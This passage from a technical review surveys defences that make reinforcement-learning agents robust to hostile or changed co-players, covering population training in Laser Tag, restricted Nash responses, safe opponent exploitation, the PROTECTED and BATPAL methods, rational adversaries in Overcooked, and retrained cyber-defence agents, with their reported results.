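Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, use much larger populations and don't claim a worst-case guarantee. They train the victim against n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights, alternating between training the victim and training the opponents. Every opponent trains for as many steps as the victim does, so the total number of training steps is n + 1 times that of training the victim alone. Czempin and Gleave then freeze the victim and measure how long a new attacker must train to beat it.

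The experiments used Laser Tag, a game in which two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform victims trained by self-play, and almost twice as many when the victim had trained against 80 opponents. The defence therefore multiplies the defender's training by 81 and the attacker's by about two.

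Attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the population-trained victims on average. Against self-play victims, attackers got worse on average after 20 million steps, apparently because their training became unstable. Which defence looks better therefore depends on how long the attacker trains.

The defence was more efficient in the second game, Simple Push, in which one agent has to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. The attack succeeded only after the researchers let the agents send each other messages through a channel that didn't affect the rewards. With the channel in place, training against two opponents made the victim much harder to exploit, and using up to 16 brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how many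 states it has.

Delay is useful if the defender can limit the attacker's practice, for instance by restricting how often outsiders may query the victim. It helps less against a co-player that interacts with the victim every day in normal operation, because each interaction gives it more practice.

### Betting on a model of the co-player

An equilibrium policy ignores everything the defender knows about the co-player's habits. *Restricted Nash response*, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) introduced in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, allows a compromise. The designer builds a model of the opponent, σ_fix, and solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise do anything:

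p × σ_fix + (1 − p) × σ_free

This is the mixture that Liu and colleagues use for partial control, with the original policy σ₀ as the model and the attack budget ε equal to 1 − p. The poker version draws once for a whole hand, while partial control draws at every step, so the two are identical in a game with a single move. The attack budget describes how much control an attacker has gained, whereas the designer sets p according to how far they trust the model and can change it freely.

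With one draw per game, the victim maximises

p × V(π, σ_fix) + (1 − p) × [min over σ of V(π, σ)]

For any p between 0 and 1, no other policy can earn more against the model without having a worse worst case, because its total would then be higher than the maximum. Varying p therefore traces a curve of the best available compromises. For rock-paper-scissors with a model that always plays rock, the curve has three corners:

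| Trust in the model, p | Equivalent attack budget | Victim's policy | Value if the model is right | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Above 2/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Below 1/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle policy gets two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the possible loss. Johanson and colleagues found a similarly favourable trade-off in two-player Texas hold'em. Their strategies were much harder to exploit than plain best responses to their model of the opponent, but still took advantage of the opponent's suspected habits.

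The same policy can also limit losses against a co-player that adapts. Suppose the attack budget is 0.2 and the co-player's original policy is rock. While the co-player stays with rock, the mixture of paper and rock guarantees 0.8 × 0.67 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.47, less than the 0.6 that paper guarantees. If the co-player learns to beat the victim, the mixture loses 0.33 per round and paper loses 1. A defender can therefore prepare for some adaptation by training for a larger attack budget than it expects. However, the defender then treats every change as hostile, so it gains nothing from a teammate that would have followed the victim to a better convention.

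### The risk of learning a false pattern

If the victim builds its model during play, an opponent can feed it false evidence. The opponent might play rock for 100 rounds, wait until the victim settles on paper, and then switch to scissors. Against a victim that starts with the equal mixture, the opponent breaks even on average over the first 100 rounds. If the victim then needs ten rounds to notice the switch, it loses ten points.

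Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, work out when a player can safely exploit an opponent in a repeated zero-sum game. They call a strategy *safe* if its expected winnings are at least the value of the game per round, whatever the opponent does. A safe player can deviate from its equilibrium strategy only to the extent that the opponent's earlier mistakes, called *gifts*, cover the possible loss. Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts, because playing all three moves with equal probability has an expected payoff of zero against every move, so that is the only safe strategy.

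If the game also has a fourth move, "pass", that always gives the other player a point, an opponent that passes once gives the victim a point. The victim can then play the mixture of paper and rock for three rounds, risking an expected loss of a third of a point in each, and its expected total still can't fall below zero. An opponent that wants to teach the victim a false pattern therefore has to give up points first, and on average it can't win back more than it gave up.

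The victim has to count expected gains here, not actual winnings. A poker player who wins a large pot through lucky cards has received no gift, so risking that money on a guess about the opponent would be unsafe.

In Kuhn poker, Ganzfried and Sandholm's more aggressive safe methods won more than a player that only chose among equilibrium strategies. Against strong opponents that changed their play, all the safe methods did better than a method that played a best response to its current model of the opponent. These protections depend on the game being zero-sum, and the victim needs to know an equilibrium strategy to identify gifts.

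### Victims that switch between policies

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets the victim adapt after deployment. The attacker falsifies the victim's observations and does not control a co-player, but the adaptation rule uses only the total reward from each episode, so a defender could also use it against a hostile co-player.

Their method, PROTECTED, prepares a small set of policies before deployment. At the start of each episode the victim draws one at random, using a weight for each policy. Afterwards it updates the weights:

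- The policy it used receives a credit equal to its reward divided by the probability of choosing it. The others receive zero.
- Each policy's new weight is proportional to exp(η × its total credit so far), where η sets the speed of adaptation.

The EXP3 algorithm divides the reward a policy earns by the probability of choosing that policy. If the victim chooses a policy a quarter of the time and earns 100 with it, EXP3 credits the policy with 400 to make up for the episodes in which the victim didn't choose it. This doesn't require retraining any network.

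With K policies, T episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the victim's average shortfall from the best single policy in the set is at most

2H × √(K ln K / T)

With five policies and 800 episodes, the bound is 20 per cent of the largest possible reward, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes about 320,000 episodes. The victims learned faster than that in the experiments, identifying their best policy within 800 episodes. Running 800 episodes is quick in a simulator but slow if every episode is a real attack.

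The set also has to contain a good response to whatever the attacker does. PROTECTED builds it one policy at a time, each time looking for one that beats every policy already in the set against at least one attacker. The researchers prove that the set may have to be very large. In one problem with two states and two actions, any set with fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4 against some attacker. For H = 20 steps, that is more than a million policies. The problem was much easier for simulated walking robots. The table compares a set of five policies with the best result among three earlier defences, using average reward per episode.

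| Robot | No attack: PROTECTED | No attack: best earlier defence | Strongest attack: PROTECTED | Strongest attack: best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 4,178 | 5,803 | 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 | 6,289 | 4,411 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 |

The gains under attack for Hopper and HalfCheetah are small compared with the standard deviation between episodes, which is more than 700 for PROTECTED. The gain for Walker2d is large in both conditions. Training took about twice as long as for the earlier defences.

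An attacker who knows that the victim can switch has a different problem from one who faces a frozen policy. Liu, Deng and colleagues write it as

min over ν of [max over ω of the average of J(π, ν) for π drawn from ω]

where ν is the attack, ω is a set of weights and J is the victim's reward. The attacker looks for the attack that does the most harm after the victim has found its best reply. Suppose that attack A leaves the victim's first policy with 0 points and its second with 10, while attack B leaves both with 4. Against a victim frozen on the first policy, A is better. Against a victim that can switch, A ends up costing it nothing beyond the search, and B holds it to 4.

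This formula still describes an attacker that picks one attack and keeps it. PROTECTED outperformed the fixed defences in experiments with changing attacks, but the attacker in those experiments switched on and off at regular intervals or at random, without reacting to the victim's choices. A purely hostile attacker that did react could not hold the victim's long-run average reward below the value of the game restricted to the victim's prepared policies, because the victim's average regret approaches zero. A co-player with its own goals might do better for itself, since the victim's algorithm, EXP3, is one of the mean-based learners that Deng and colleagues showed how to steer.

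### Teams that estimate who is hostile

A cooperative team has to work out which member has gone wrong, and how badly, while an episode is still running. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, train a team for this without assuming that the hijacked member wants to do as much harm as possible. It might be faulty, or pursue some other goal. Their method, BATPAL, sorts possible attackers by severity:

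severity = (normal reward − reward under the attack) / (normal reward − reward under the worst attack)

All three rewards come from a reference team that trained without attackers. If that team normally earns 100 and the worst saboteur cuts this to 20, an attacker that leaves it with 60 has a severity of 0.5.

BATPAL divides attack severity into four classes and trains an attacker for each. Each attacker learns to do as much damage as possible to the team currently in training, but its damage to the reference team must stay within its class. Without this constraint, all four attackers could learn the same behaviour. Meanwhile, a recurrent network learns to estimate, from what each agent has seen so far, which agents are compromised and how severe the attack is. The agents' policies take this estimate as input.

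Kazari and Dán prove that sorting attackers by severity limits how much a cautious team gives up. If a team prepares for the worst attacker in class k of K, its shortfall against any other attacker in that class is at most k/K of the range between normal and worst reward. In the example, the limit is 20 points for the mildest of four classes, whereas with a single class it would be 80 for every attacker. The proof assumes the agents see the full state.

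The experiments compared BATPAL with several earlier defences, including the partial-control defence of Liu and colleagues and the Bayesian-game defence of Li, Guo and colleagues. The table gives winning rates in a StarCraft II battle with five agents. The last column gives the rate for a team that trained against that particular attacker and knew it was coming.

| Attacker | BATPAL | Partial-control defence | Bayesian-game defence | Team that knows the attacker |
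|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained against the partial-control defence | 50% | 64% | 15% | 69% |
| Trained against the Bayesian-game defence | 38% | 4% | 20% | 65% |
| New, aims for the most damage | 72% | 22% | 35% | 75% |
| New, balances damage and stealth | 52% | 12% | 27% | 83% |
| New, puts more weight on stealth | 71% | 57% | 56% | 90% |

The partial-control defence won 64 per cent of battles against the attacker it had trained with and 4 per cent against an attacker trained for a different defence. A policy prepared for its worst attacker could not do so much worse against another attacker with the same powers. Either training did not reach the worst attacker, or the other attackers had more control than the defence was designed for. This setting is also harder than the two-player games in which Liu and colleagues ran their experiments.

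Against the first new attacker, BATPAL reaches 72 per cent, and a team that knows its attacker reaches 75. Against the second, the figures are 52 and 83 per cent, so Kazari and Dán's description of BATPAL's performance as close to that of the informed team is accurate only for the first attacker.

Removing the estimate of who is hostile cut BATPAL's winning rate against the first new attacker from 72 to 33 per cent. Replacing the estimate with the true answer during training was almost as harmful, giving 34 per cent. Kazari and Dán explain that a severity class indicates how much damage an attacker does but not how it behaves. Training against four fixed attackers with different goals gave 42 per cent, so the variety of attackers alone does not explain the method's success.

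BATPAL's agents adapt within an episode, but the model assumes that the hijacked agent's goal stays fixed until the episode ends. A saboteur that imitated a mild fault for the first half of a battle would violate that assumption and target the other agents' estimate of its goal.

### Sensible training partners

In cooperative games, adversarial training with an unrestricted adversary produces an agent that ruins the task, a problem that *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* calls *self-sabotage*. In Overcooked, agents trained with two earlier methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners could not serve any food.

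Allowing only rational adversaries, which play a best response to some possible partner, prevents this. That condition is hard to enforce directly, so the method adds a second agent, the *manipulator*:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns only to earn as much as possible with it.
2. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to steer what the adversary learns.
3. Its aim is for the adversary to do badly when it later plays with the victim.

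The adversary learns habits that work well with the manipulator but happen to clash with the victim's, so any harm is incidental. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

An adversary that behaves sensibly can still greatly reduce a victim's score. In one Overcooked kitchen, a victim trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversary found in this way. The victim's policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary moved counterclockwise. Two cooks who both went counterclockwise could have worked together well. If a co-player's owner retrained it with different partners, it might pick up such a habit without anyone intending an attack.

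The researchers measured the benefit of training with these adversaries in a game where two agents, who cannot see each other's position, earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour. In one test, they searched for rational partners with whom another agent would do well but the victim would not. A victim trained by self-play earned 0.98 in training and 0.16 in this test. A victim trained with a rational adversary and a similar objective earned 0.93 in training and 0.84 in the test. Every victim earned zero against an unrestricted saboteur that collected no coins.

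When a teammate is hijacked, this kind of training therefore addresses the steps on which the teammate's original policy is in control. If the owner's retraining always ends in a best response to some partner, the resulting policy stays within the set of rational co-players, whichever convention it adopts. A teammate that is still being retrained may be outside that set. The method also needs a simulator in which the defender can differentiate through another agent's learning steps, which takes a lot of compute.

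### Attackers that acquire new moves

All of these defences assume a fixed list of possible actions. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) studies what happens when the attacker's list grows. The victim is a program that defends a simulated company network of 13 machines. It can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious software or restore a machine to a safe state, but restoring a machine interrupts legitimate users.

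The original defenders trained against two scripted attackers. One heads straight for the most important server, and the other takes over each part of the network before moving on. Neither changes its plan in response to the defender. The researchers then gave the attacker a way to disrupt services and a quieter form of intrusion, which monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of detecting, down from 95 per cent. If an attack needs three intrusions and each detection is independent, the attack would go unnoticed in about 1 in 8,000 attempts at the old rate and 73 per cent of attempts at the new one.

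There was no script for using the new actions well, so the researchers trained attackers against the frozen defenders. They rewarded progress through the stages of an attack, because a reward only for reaching the final target would have come too rarely to guide learning. They represented the stages as a *behaviour tree*, a diagram that breaks a goal into smaller tasks. These attackers succeeded more often than ones trained with the simulator's original reward.

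Potteiger and colleagues then retrained the defenders against the learned attackers. They report that this significantly raised the defenders' rewards and reduced the attackers' success, while the defenders remained robust against the two scripted attackers. That retained robustness is notable because retraining the runner only against its attacker had ruined its ordinary play.

A worst-case guarantee calculated before the new actions existed would not have covered these attackers, even if the calculation had been exact. But the retrained defender is again a fixed policy, and new attackers kept finding ways past the retrained runner and the defended Go programs. To measure the lasting benefit of retraining, a tester would have to freeze the new defender, train another attacker with the same resources, and compare its success with the first attacker's.
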